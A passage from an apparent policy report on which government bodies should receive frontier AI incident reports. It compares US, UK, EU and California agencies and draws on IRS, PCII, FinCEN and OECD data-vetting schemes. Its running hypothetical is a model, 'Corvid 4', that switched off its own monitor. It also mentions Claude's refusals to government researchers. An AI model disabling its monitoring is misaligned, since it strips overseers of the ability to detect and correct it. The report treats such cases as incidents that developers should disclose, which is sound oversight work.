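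The US government has made some progress since then, but it was still building this capacity in May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls on the government to add AI to its existing incident response procedures. CAISI has since issued practices for incident readiness during training and evaluation, according to NIST, its parent institute. Such guidance may help developers prepare, but it doesn't give the government a response team.

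The best evidence of a body's capacity to act would be an unannounced drill. An examiner could send in an invented report on a Saturday night and time how long the body takes to reach someone at the developer who can stop the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has technical competence but limited capacity to act. It might do well on the technical part of such a drill, but it has no statutory power to make a developer stop anything.

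### What four bodies have to work with

The table compares two national testing bodies with the EU and California offices that receive compulsory reports.

| Body | Staff and money | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | About $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Voluntary agreements |
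| AI Office (EU) | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand documents, test models, restrict or recall them, and propose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | A general disaster agency, with no AI staffing requirement in SB 53 | Receives, reviews and shares reports; only the attorney general can sue for penalties |

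The UK figure is an estimate from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News that puts CAISSI's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISSI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027. Congress was still considering the request in June. Even with the full increase, CAISSI would have about a third of the British budget.

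NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists many duties: voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, assessments of foreign models and work on international standards. The list doesn't include receiving incident reports or any enforcement power. IFP, a think tank, finds that briefings to policymakers on AI risks are infrequent because the government lacks experts, and that many critical questions go unanswered.

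Other candidates aren't obviously better resourced. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kolt and colleagues also name, has a budget of $8.0 million for all its work, according to the House Science Committee (2026). CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, would be a natural specialist recipient for a report on stolen model weights. But MeriTalk reports that the agency has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, and that the administration has proposed cutting its budget by a further $707 million.

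The comparison suggests that powers and expertise often belong to different bodies. The UK institute has far more money than CAISSI but no more authority over developers. California's office has a legal right to reports but will need specialist help to evaluate them. Of the four, the EU's AI Office has the best combination of powers and expertise in theory, though many of its staff are lawyers and policy specialists, and it must administer a large new law as well as read incident reports.

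### What Article 70 asks of national authorities

Article 70 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, closely resembles the list in Kolt and colleagues' paper. It requires each member state to give its national authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. The authorities must have enough "permanently available" personnel with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. They must also have adequate cybersecurity and work independently, impartially and without bias.

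Article 70 covers all four characteristics in binding law, but it doesn't make them a condition of receiving information. An authority that lacks them still receives whatever must be sent to it under the Act. Member states must assess their authorities' competence and resource needs every year, and report to the European Commission on resources every two years. They are judging their own authorities, and the word "adequate" gives them a lot of discretion. "Permanently available" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that someone is always on call or just that the experts have permanent jobs.

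Article 70 also mostly applies to bodies that won't be the first to read Halden's report. Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the Act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. A company whose model poses systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The AI Office isn't a national authority, so Article 70's requirements don't bind it. The Act requires the Commission to develop expertise through the office, but in much more general terms than Article 70 uses.

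The AI Office is probably better equipped than many national authorities, so this is less alarming than it sounds. Even so, it shows that legislators can write detailed criteria for recipients that don't cover the main recipient.

### What independence means

Kolt and colleagues emphasize incentives. Applied to incident reports, this means that a body is independent if its response depends on what happened, and not on who filed the report or how the outcome would affect the body and its superiors.

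An official can be impartial without being neutral about AI. She may believe that frontier models are extremely dangerous and argue for strict rules, and still treat Halden exactly as she treats its competitors. Independence from ministers is neither necessary for impartiality nor enough to ensure it. A unit inside a ministry can be impartial if the minister has no stake in the result, while a commission that no minister can direct may depend on developers for its fees or for its staff's next jobs.

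Governments have several kinds of stake in AI companies. One that buys Corvid 4 for its own offices may play down a fault to avoid replacing the model, or use the fault to bargain for a lower price. One that invests in Halden, directly or through a fund, loses money if a harsh response hurts the company. If the government is in court against Halden, its lawyers will read the report for evidence. And if Corvid 4 switched off its monitor while working for a government department, officials there may want everyone to forget the incident as much as Halden does. These interests can conflict even within one government, so officials may be either too soft or too hard on developers.

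A body that promotes an industry also has a stake in it. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed support for the adoption of American AI, at home and abroad, among the center's areas of focus. The center's current duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An official with that duty may not welcome an incident report that would give foreign regulators a good argument for regulating American AI.

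The center's position within the government has also become less clear. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had stopped publishing its research. ABC News reports that critics worry politicians could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, leaving the center with more capacity but less independence.

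Turnover in the director's job makes it hard to predict how the center would treat anyone. SecureWorld reports that Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. He had given up his Anthropic equity to take the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), and NIST's director took over as acting head.

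The Burns case shows how competence and independence can conflict. Many of the people who can read Corvid 4's log learned to do so at a frontier developer, so a strict rule against industry ties would exclude much of the talent. There is little evidence on where officials go after they leave government. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. This slightly eases the concern that officials might favor a future employer, but chief AI officers generally manage their own agencies' use of AI and don't supervise developers.

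An agency can show some independence by rating each report's severity before it sees the developer's name, and by recording every outside instruction. An examiner could also give two groups of the agency's analysts the same invented report, with Halden named in one version and a company the government likes in the other, and compare their recommendations. This would detect bias among the analysts but not an order from a minister. To judge how well the agency could resist such an order, it is more useful to know who can dismiss its head, and for what reasons.

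### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic began as a disagreement between a customer and a supplier. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. He issued the formal determination four days later, on March 3, 2026.

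Hegseth based the designation on two statutes. In August, a federal court in California struck down the designation under one of them. The court found that the statute didn't authorize the designation and that the government was unconstitutionally retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim.

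In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands unless the full court reverses this ruling too. Anthropic estimates that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*).

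The evidence that persuaded the appeals court matters for incident reporting. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government relied on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that an operation the department might carry out would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held, over a dissent, that the law doesn't require bad intent by the developer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

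None of these accounts suggests that the department used an incident report against Anthropic. But incident reports contain the same kind of evidence, of a model behaving unexpectedly and its developer then fixing the problem. If a few refusals can help exclude a company that meant no harm, a signed account of how Corvid 4 switched off its monitor might do so more easily. A developer that sells to the department, or wants to, would therefore have good reason to worry about who reads its reports. Sending them only to CAISSI might not remove that worry, because CAISSI's duties already include working with the Defense Department on evaluations, and the two might also come to share incident reports.

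The department has a strong claim to know about faults in this software, because soldiers may depend on it and could die if it fails. It would be strange for one part of the government to know that a model disables its monitors while another part installs it on a ship. Still, it would be better for the department to require this information in its contracts with every supplier. If it relies on safety reports instead, it will learn most about the companies that report candidly and may punish them for it.

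Seventeen former national security officials argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the department had made its decision before finding reasons for it. The appeals court was not persuaded that the designation was unlawful, and the brief is not neutral evidence. Still, an official who has already made up her mind about a company will look in its incident report for evidence that supports her view, and may find some.

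The Defense Department has secure networks, technical staff, money and legal authority, so independence is probably the hardest criterion for it to meet. But its difficulty is with Anthropic in particular, so it might judge a report from Halden quite fairly. Weak security, by contrast, endangers every developer whose reports an agency holds.

It would be better to have a second body ready to receive attributed reports when the usual recipient has a conflict of interest, as another judge takes over when the first one owns shares in the defendant. If an agency were simply barred from reading reports from developers it is in a dispute with, Halden would have an incentive to sue any agency it wanted to avoid.

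### The Federal Trade Commission and the case for enforcement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of Kolt and colleagues' candidates to receive reports, raises a different problem: it could use a report against the developer that filed it. The FTC enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and in late September 2026 an official confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. If Halden had told customers that no model could switch off its own monitoring, its report on Corvid 4 would help the FTC show that this was false.

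So an agency could use a named report against whoever filed it. If the FTC did, that wouldn't show a lack of independence, because its lawyers would be enforcing a law that applies to all of Halden's competitors, and the agency would gain nothing as a customer or an investor. The investigation covers several companies, so it looks less like revenge on one of them, though an official with a grudge could still choose which reports to pursue first.

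There is a good argument for letting agencies use what they know to enforce the law. If officials learn that a company has broken the law and do nothing, the public might reasonably question why it funds them. Enforcement can also make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a study of laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. On average, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1%, possibly because the laws deterred unsafe practices. Some states had excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, even when the thief also took the key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

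These figures show that compulsory reporting can do some good even if companies don't trust the agency. They may not apply to near misses, though. A company that hides a data breach risks discovery because the victims may notice and complain, while a near miss inside Halden may leave no trace outside the company.

Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems are meant both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. They suggest that governments with both goals may need separate systems. But a test of independence shouldn't exclude an agency just because it enforces the law, since legislators who want to keep reports out of prosecutions can restrict how agencies use them. It should exclude only agencies that might treat two identical reports differently because of who filed them.

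### Whether the criteria are circular

One objection to these criteria is that they are circular. An office needs competence before it can see attributed reports, but it needs to work on real incidents to become competent, so a new office might never qualify. Kolt and colleagues concede that building up government's abilities will take "significant time and talent", so a government that waits until an office is ready may wait a long time.

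The objection holds mainly for the skill of investigating incidents and for the habits that make a response procedure work. An agency can secure its servers before any reports arrive, a legislature can grant it powers at any time, and reading reports doesn't make anyone impartial. Even competence can develop in other ways, as CAISSI's experience of testing models suggests.

Funding may be the bigger problem. Legislators are unlikely to pay for ten specialists in an office that receives no reports yet, and the office won't qualify to receive reports without specialists. The public funding that Kolt and colleagues propose for agencies would solve this, but only if it arrives well before the reports do, since hiring takes time.

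The usual reply to the circularity objection is to give an office access in stages. It could begin with invented reports and public accounts of past incidents, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It could then receive anonymized reports, then reports that name the developer but concern problems the developer has already fixed, and finally reports of live incidents.

This reply works reasonably well, with two complications. First, a detailed anonymized report can reveal the developer to an informed reader, so the office needs good security from the second stage onwards. Only the tests of competence and practiced response can wait. Second, real reports may be scarce. If the industry reports a dozen incidents a year, a trainee will see only those twelve in her first year, but she could work through that many invented ones in a day. Most of the training will therefore have to use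 invented incidents, even with generous access to real reports.

Anonymized reports also give trainees no practice at questioning a developer, which is probably the most valuable skill and the one hardest to learn without knowing the developer's name. Trainees could learn it by working for a few months at an agency that already qualifies to receive named reports. The first agency to qualify will have nowhere to send its trainees, so it may have to start them on named reports about old, repaired faults, where a clumsy question or even a leak would do little harm.

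## How other fields approve government bodies for sensitive data

Government agencies already have to qualify before they can receive some kinds of sensitive data. For example, a child-support office that wants a parent's tax records must first convince the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that it can protect them. Governments run similar schemes for companies' reports on weaknesses in dams and power grids, the names of people who own companies, and the bank-account data that tax authorities send abroad. These schemes mostly check whether a recipient will keep the data secure and use it properly. None examines the recipient's technical competence or independence in any depth, so they are precedents for only part of what Kolt and colleagues want for AI incident reports.

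### Federal tax data

Section 6103 of the US tax code makes tax returns confidential, then lists the agencies that may have them and for what purposes. About 280 federal, state and local bodies were receiving tax data in 2014, according to *The Office of Safeguards Should Improve Management Oversight and Internal Controls* (2014), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), who audits the IRS. These bodies used the data, for example, to find delinquent taxpayers or judge whether someone could pay a defaulted debt.

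According to the IRS's *Publication 1075*, an agency on the list must also show "to the satisfaction of the IRS" that it can keep the data confidential. This is very close to the condition that Kolt and colleagues propose for developers' names, but it also specifies who judges the evidence, which they leave open.

The agency has to file a security report at least 90 days before it wants the data. The report covers who will use the data and why, where the agency will store it, how it will move between offices and how staff will destroy it. The head of the agency or a delegate signs it. The IRS's *Safeguard Review Program* (2025), the manual for the office that runs the scheme, also requires a new agency to supply an assessment of its systems, a written authorization to operate them and evidence that its most important controls exist. The IRS has to approve the report before it releases any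 data.

The IRS later inspects the agency, typically every three years. Its specialists visit in person, connect remotely, or both. They read the agency's policies, scan its computers, tour the data center and watch staff work. They interview employees and may also interview cleaners, security guards and other tenants of the building, who may know whether staff keep doors locked. Between inspections, the agency reports every year on what has changed. It must also tell the IRS and TIGTA about a possible breach within 24 hours of discovering it, without waiting to investigate.

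Inspectors grade the severity of each weakness they find. The agency must submit a plan for any critical weakness within about a week and fix it within three months. It has up to a year to fix a minor one. If the agency doesn't cooperate, the IRS can cut off the data. Under the manual, staff should negotiate first, then send a warning that allows 30 days for a reply, then a second notice that allows another 30. The agency can also appeal to the IRS commissioner. The IRS can skip the wait if continued disclosure would seriously impair tax administration. It can also cut off only part of the data, for instance by suspending just electronic transfers when only the agency's computers are at fault.

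The definitions matter as much as the procedure. Under *Publication 1075*, information about someone's tax affairs stays protected even after the IRS deletes the name, address and identification number, and so does anything a recipient derives from it. Under the manual, confirming that a person has filed a return counts as a disclosure. If a law on AI incidents copied these definitions, the anonymized report on Corvid 4 would need the same protection as the one that names Halden Labs, and so would an analyst's notes on them. An official couldn't tell a journalist whether Halden had filed anything. These rules are strict, but they suit reports from which an informed reader can often guess the developer.

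### What auditors found

In 2014, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS was releasing tax data to agencies based on their written accounts of their own security, and didn't inspect them in person until one to three years later. IRS managers defended this order, arguing that an early visit couldn't show how an agency's safeguards worked in practice because the agency wouldn't have any tax data yet. They also said that agencies don't always describe their processes accurately, so inspectors may not learn where all the data is kept until after it has arrived.

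The managers' second argument partly undermines the first, because releasing data on the basis of paperwork is risky if agencies' paperwork is often inaccurate. An early visit can establish whether the servers exist and whether staff know the rules, though it can't test habits. A visit can also come too early. When state health-insurance exchanges were about to start receiving tax data, a separate IRS team visited some agencies in advance, but the agencies hadn't finished building their systems.

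TIGTA recommended a visit or an independent security assessment before the first release, and the IRS partly agreed. The 2025 manual requires more evidence in advance than the IRS used to require, but the IRS still doesn't have to visit before release. It reserves the right to do so if the agency's evidence is incomplete.

Ten years later the inspections themselves were going well. TIGTA's *Efforts to Oversee State Agency Access to Federal Tax Information* (2024) found that the IRS had inspected 98% of active state agencies within three years. The agencies' own duties were the weaker part:

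| Duty of state agencies in 2022 | Number due | On time | Late, missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual security report | 251 | 135 (54%) | 104 late, 12 never arrived |
| Notice of a data incident within 24 hours | 66 | 51 (77%) | 15 late |
| Plan to fix critical weaknesses within seven days | 63 | 41 (65%) | 19 late or missing, 3 with no recorded date |

A late report doesn't mean that data leaked, and 25 of the 104 late reports had arrived on time but needed corrections. However, one report was 392 days late, which is longer than the interval between reports. The figures on critical weaknesses are more worrying. The IRS completed 87 inspections of state agencies in 2022. If these included all 63 agencies that owed plans, inspectors found at least one critical weakness in about 72% of the agencies they visited. All of those agencies had presumably had their security reports approved,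 so the inspections find problems that the paperwork misses.

The IRS seldom has to cut off an agency's access to tax data over missing paperwork. Its rules allow this only after an agency has missed two annual reports in a row. Three agencies had done so. Two no longer received tax data, and the third had tried to file, but the IRS couldn't open the attachments.

None of this shows how many leaks the scheme prevented, because nobody knows what the agencies would have done without it. Security inspections may also miss misuse by people with legitimate access. *Taxpayer Confidentiality*, a 1999 GAO report, cites a review that described possibly inappropriate requests for and use of taxpayer information at a Veterans Affairs center. The department's inspector general, not the IRS, conducted that review.

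The IRS has security problems of its own. FedScoop's *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says* reports that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration gave the agency's security program a failing rating for fiscal year 2026. Six of the seven systems that auditors sampled had critical flaws that the IRS hadn't fixed within 30 days. A state official who has just received a list of critical findings from the IRS might reasonably object to this, although an agency with poor security can still be good at inspecting others.

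### The transfer of taxpayers' addresses to ICE

The scheme was tested in 2025, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wanted taxpayers' addresses. ICE was already getting some tax data through the Justice Department, so the IRS had inspected ICE's safeguards and reported weaknesses in November 2023. FedScoop's *Watchdog flags security issues with IRS-ICE data-sharing agreement* reports that ICE hadn't submitted a plan to correct them when it signed a new data-sharing agreement in April 2025. In June, ICE asked for more than 1.2 million records. The IRS gave it about 47,000 addresses while some of the 2023 findings were still unresolved. In July, ICE reported what it was doing about them but gave no completion dates.

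The inspection found weaknesses well before the transfer, but an open finding didn't automatically block a new agreement, and nobody with the power to refuse one did so. The number of open findings is redacted, so they may not have been serious enough to justify a refusal. Still, an agency with no plan to fix its known weaknesses is close to a clear case for suspension under the IRS's own rules.

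A second check also failed. The law requires an agency that wants a taxpayer's address to supply the person's name and address first, as CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* explains. This requirement is meant to limit access to the records of people the government has already identified. The IRS's automated matching process sometimes accepted incomplete addresses as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal* (2026).

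On 24 February 2026, an appeals court declined to restrict sharing under the IRS-ICE agreement while a lawsuit continued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*. Two days later, a judge in a separate case ruled that the IRS had violated taxpayer privacy law about 42,695 times, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026). FedScoop reports that an appeals court later upheld a block on the sharing and warned that officials could face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for willful disclosure.

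TIGTA published its evaluation, *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons*, in June 2026, about a year after ICE's request. The evaluation made no recommendations, but TIGTA planned to share its security concerns with the inspector general for the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department.

The IRS and ICE answer to the same president, who wanted immigration officers to have the taxpayer data, and the acting IRS commissioner resigned over the agreement to share it. A body that vets recipients therefore needs some of the independence that Kolt and colleagues want recipients to have. Otherwise it may inspect small state offices carefully but approve, with little scrutiny, the powerful federal agency that most needs checking.

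### Weaknesses in critical infrastructure

A second American scheme covers a subject closer to AI incident reporting. Companies that run dams, pipelines or power grids can voluntarily tell the federal government about their weaknesses. If the information qualifies, CISA labels it Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 then exempts it from federal, state and local public-records laws, and the regulation under the Act bars agencies from using it for other regulatory purposes. Most of these provisions resemble ones in the AI Incident Reporting Act.

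A state or local body that wants Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) must first become accredited. It signs an agreement with the PCII program and appoints a PCII officer, who is responsible for how the body handles the information. Each user must complete training, have a job connected with protecting infrastructure, and have a reason to see the particular document. Users outside the federal government must also sign a nondisclosure agreement.

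After that, the scheme relies heavily on the PCII officer, who must run a self-inspection program. This is much cheaper than sending federal inspectors to every county emergency office, but it is also weaker, because the officer works for the body she inspects and may be reluctant to report her boss.

The rules on what happens after a leak are better. The program must notify the company whose information leaked, unless that would hamper an investigation or harm security. A federal employee who knowingly discloses PCII without permission can lose her job and go to prison for up to a year. State and local employees face only whatever penalties their own state's law provides. But a state body can't share PCII with anyone else without the written consent of the company that submitted it. California's rule for AI incident reports, by contrast, only requires officials to "strongly consider" the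 risks of sharing.

Accreditation hasn't always been enough to win companies' trust. GAO reported in 2006 that the program had received only about 260 submissions in roughly its first two years. Companies wanted more assurance about who would see their information and how the government would use it, and they wanted to know what they would gain. The finding is old, and it applies less well to compulsory reporting because the program was voluntary.

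### Company ownership data

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, has the most detailed rules of the four. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to tell FinCEN who really owns them. In December 2023, FinCEN issued a rule on which government bodies could see this information and on what terms.

To receive data from FinCEN, a federal agency must sign an agreement that covers its security plans, its limits on passing the data on and its duty to accept audits. The agency's head must personally approve its standards and certify them to FinCEN. The agency must also store the data in a secure system and keep a permanent record of each request, including who made it and why. State and local police need a court's authorization as well.

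The agency certifies its compliance every six months. Every year, it reports on its procedures and audits its own use of the data, and FinCEN conducts a separate audit. If an agency breaks the rules or requests data for an unlawful purpose, FinCEN can suspend it for any length of time or exclude it permanently. FinCEN can also suspend a single official, so that the agency can keep working while someone investigates a suspicious search.

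The agency head's personal signature is probably the most useful idea here. Signing takes almost no effort and makes it harder for her to claim later that security was the technicians' responsibility. But it can become a formality if she signs whatever her staff give her twice a year.

There has been little chance to find out which happens. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies created in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report. FinCEN had expected reports from more than 32 million companies, and the exemption removed nearly all of them. FinCEN didn't repeal the access rule, but the rule now protects far fewer reports. It is therefore useful for drafting ideas but provides little evidence of how such a rule works in practice.

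### Account data sent abroad

The fourth scheme vets whole countries. Under an OECD standard, banks report accounts held by residents of other countries to the local tax authority, which sends the data to those countries once a year. The sending country has good reason to worry about leaks, because criminals could use the data to learn who is rich and where they bank.

The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which the OECD hosts, assesses each country before the country starts to receive data and again after exchanges have begun. Security experts from other members' tax authorities examine the country's confidentiality laws, how its tax authority manages information security, and its procedures for dealing with breaches. These foreign experts may be tougher than an agency's own inspectors, but they may also be lenient because their own countries will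 be assessed too.

A country that falls short gets recommendations and must keep sending data, but it receives none until it has fixed the problems. (Some places with no income tax choose to send data without receiving any because they have no use for it.) Because the duty to send data doesn't depend on being approved to receive it, a country can't avoid reporting by having poor computer systems, and it has an incentive to improve them.

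A recipient can fail to protect data after exchanges begin, as Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency did. Bulgaria had been exchanging account data since 2017, so it had presumably satisfied the assessors. On 15 July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that someone had broken into the agency's systems and that personal data on more than six million people was online. In August, the data-protection regulator fined the agency 5.1 million leva, about €2.6 million.

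Other countries stopped sending account data to Bulgaria. Their agreement lets any participant suspend exchange immediately, by written notice, when another seriously violates the confidentiality rules. That is far quicker than the IRS's two 30-day notices. But the clause doesn't specify what a suspended country must do to be readmitted, how long anyone has to decide, or whether one partner may resume while another refuses. A tax authority can keep operating under that uncertainty for a year or two. In 2021 the European Union added its own rule letting any member state suspend exchange with one that has suffered a data breach.

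Some of the people whose data leaked sued for damages, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In December 2023 the court held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that an agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency bears the burden of proving it was adequate. This would be a sensible rule for readmission too. Senders could suspend transfers as a precaution as soon as a breach occurs, and the recipient would then have to show that it had taken reasonable care or had since fixed its security.

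### The four schemes side by side

| | Tax data (IRS) | Infrastructure weaknesses (PCII) | Company ownership (FinCEN) | Foreign account data (Global Forum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Federal, state and local agencies | State and local bodies | Agencies, mainly in law enforcement and national security | Countries |
| What they must show | Approved security report with evidence, 90 days ahead | Signed agreement, responsible officer, trained users | Signed agreement, secure system, head's personal certification | Adequate laws, security management and breach procedures |
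| Who checks | IRS inspectors | Mostly the body's own PCII officer | The agency itself and FinCEN | Experts from other countries |
| How often | Report yearly, inspection about every three years | Continuing self-inspection | Certification every six months, audits yearly | Before exchange and again afterwards |
| What happens on failure | Deadlines for repair, then full or partial cutoff | Notice to the company, penalties for federal staff | Suspension or exclusion of an agency or one official | Country sends data but receives none |
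| Evidence from practice | Inspections find many weaknesses; open findings didn't stop the ICE transfer | Few submissions by 2006 | Very little | An assessed country still suffered a huge breach |

### What carries over to AI incident reports

Tax data comes in millions of nearly identical files and is rarely urgent. Frontier developers may file a dozen incident reports a year, all different, and some will concern incidents that are still under way. These differences make some parts of the approval schemes easier to copy and others nearly useless.

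Inspecting bodies before giving them access would be more practical for AI incident reports than for tax data. The IRS has to complete about 84 inspections a year to visit 251 agencies every three years. If ten bodies received AI incident reports, one small team could inspect each of them before it received any and then once a year. The objection that IRS managers raised in 2014 would still apply, since inspectors can't watch staff handle reports that haven't arrived. But they could ask staff to handle invented reports, which is much easier to arrange for a dozen documents than for millions of tax files.

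The number of recipients may grow large. Wei and Heim describe how reports of harm from farm pesticides pass through poison control centers, hospitals, laboratories, most state governments and several federal and international bodies, because no single group sees all the harm. They think information about AI incidents could become just as scattered. If it does, the vetting body will need a staff like the IRS's or have to trust local officers, as the PCII program does.

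Uniform standards would work less well for incident reports. The IRS can apply one set of rules to all tax data because one taxpayer's file is roughly as sensitive as another's, but incident reports vary much more. Wei and Heim point out that sharing details of security vulnerabilities carries risks, while sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning. A possible remedy, based on the IRS's partial cutoffs, is to approve a body for some kinds of report and not others.

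Access logs are also less useful for catching misuse of incident reports than of tax files. An IRS clerk who opens the returns of 300 neighbors stands out from colleagues who open only their assigned files. But an official who opens Halden's report to help a friend at a rival company leaves the same single log entry as one who opens it for work. FinCEN's requirement to record a reason for each request helps a little, because a supervisor can compare the reason with the official's assignments. With so few reports, a supervisor could plausibly check every entry.

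The IRS also asks whether agencies use the data they receive. A state tax agency that keeps getting data it can't use has to discuss stopping the supply. This is a good way to reduce the number of copies, but it would work badly for incident reports. An agency might take no action on eleven reports and prevent a disaster with the twelfth. A better test would be whether the agency reads the reports promptly and can explain why it didn't act.

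The greatest difference is time. Under the FRONTIER Act, Halden would usually have 72 hours to report, which is too short for a 90-day approval, so agencies must be approved before an incident occurs. Suspension is also harder, because an AI office that can't see reports for six months may miss a crucial one, while a tax office that loses its data for that long can often collect the money later. Cutting off a careless recipient is safe only if another approved body can take over its work, which none of the four schemes had to provide for.

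The Global Forum's separation of sending from receiving could apply to AI incident reports almost unchanged. A developer would still have to report, and a state office might still have to pass reports on to a federal one, even if the state office hadn't qualified to receive anything in return. That way, weak security wouldn't excuse a state from warning others.

Developers will want to read the inspectors' findings about any agency that holds their reports, but the tax scheme offers little precedent for this. The IRS treats its safeguard reports as confidential and forbids recipients to release them without permission, because a list of an agency's weaknesses would help attackers. Halden has a fair claim to know whether an agency passed, when it was last inspected and whether any critical weakness is overdue for repair, but it doesn't need to know which server has the flaw.

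Developers are also better placed than taxpayers to defend themselves. Most of the people whose addresses went to ICE probably didn't know about it at the time, and advocacy groups had to sue on taxpayers' behalf. Halden would have lawyers monitoring the use of its report from the day it filed. But a lawsuit is of limited use once an agency has read a report. ICE received the addresses in the summer of 2025, and the judge didn't rule on the IRS's disclosures until February 2026.

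## Setting the criteria for AI reports and checking that they are met

The most useful check on an agency happens before it opens a report, because a developer that sues over a misused report may wait months for a ruling. It is usually better if different people write the criteria and decide whether an agency meets them, because an assessor who can also rewrite the criteria may lower the standard for an agency that is about to fail.

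### Who could set the test and judge it

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Can bind every agency and name a substitute when one fails | Works slowly and writes vague standards |
| First recipient body | Knows what the report says and who is asking for it | Has its own reasons to share too much or too little |
| Inspector general | Already has access to the agency's systems and staff | Covers one agency and can't stop the flow of reports |
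| Outside assessor | Can compare agencies and bring in AI specialists | Has no access unless the law grants it, and may depend on the industry |
| Developers | Have the most to lose from a leak, so they will look hard for weaknesses | Can fail any agency that might investigate them |

A legislature is the natural body to write the basic rules, but it should leave details such as the testing method to specialists. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will have a new opportunity to regulate AI when they take over Congress in 2027, but that lawmaking moves much more slowly than the technology. A statute that listed approved software would soon be out of date. The legislature could instead require a result, for example that skilled testers tried to break in during the past year and never reached the reports.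 It should also set the consequences for an agency that fails to meet the requirement.

California already lets the first recipient of a report, its emergency office, decide who else may see it. People may blame the office if it sends Halden Labs' report to a careless agency and the report leaks, but nobody is likely to find out if it withholds a report that would have helped another agency. A cautious office will therefore share too little, while an office under pressure from the governor may share whatever the governor wants.

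Inspectors general are a good source of evidence on their agencies' security because they test it every year. But those tests don't cover whether anyone at the agency can read a model's log, and two inspectors may judge the same weakness differently.

An outside assessor could score every agency against one standard, much as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did for developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, and gave quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement with each score. An agency that received such an assessment could see where it had lost marks and dispute particular scores. The researchers acknowledge that scoring is partly subjective and that a company's documents may not match what it does. An assessor of agencies would therefore have to visit them as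 well as read their policies, and would have to keep some quotations secret because they might reveal weaknesses in an agency's security.

Outside assessment may also be politically realistic. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena in September that third-party auditing had support from large AI developers and safety advocates. He was talking about audits of developers, though, and agencies may be less supportive of audits of themselves.

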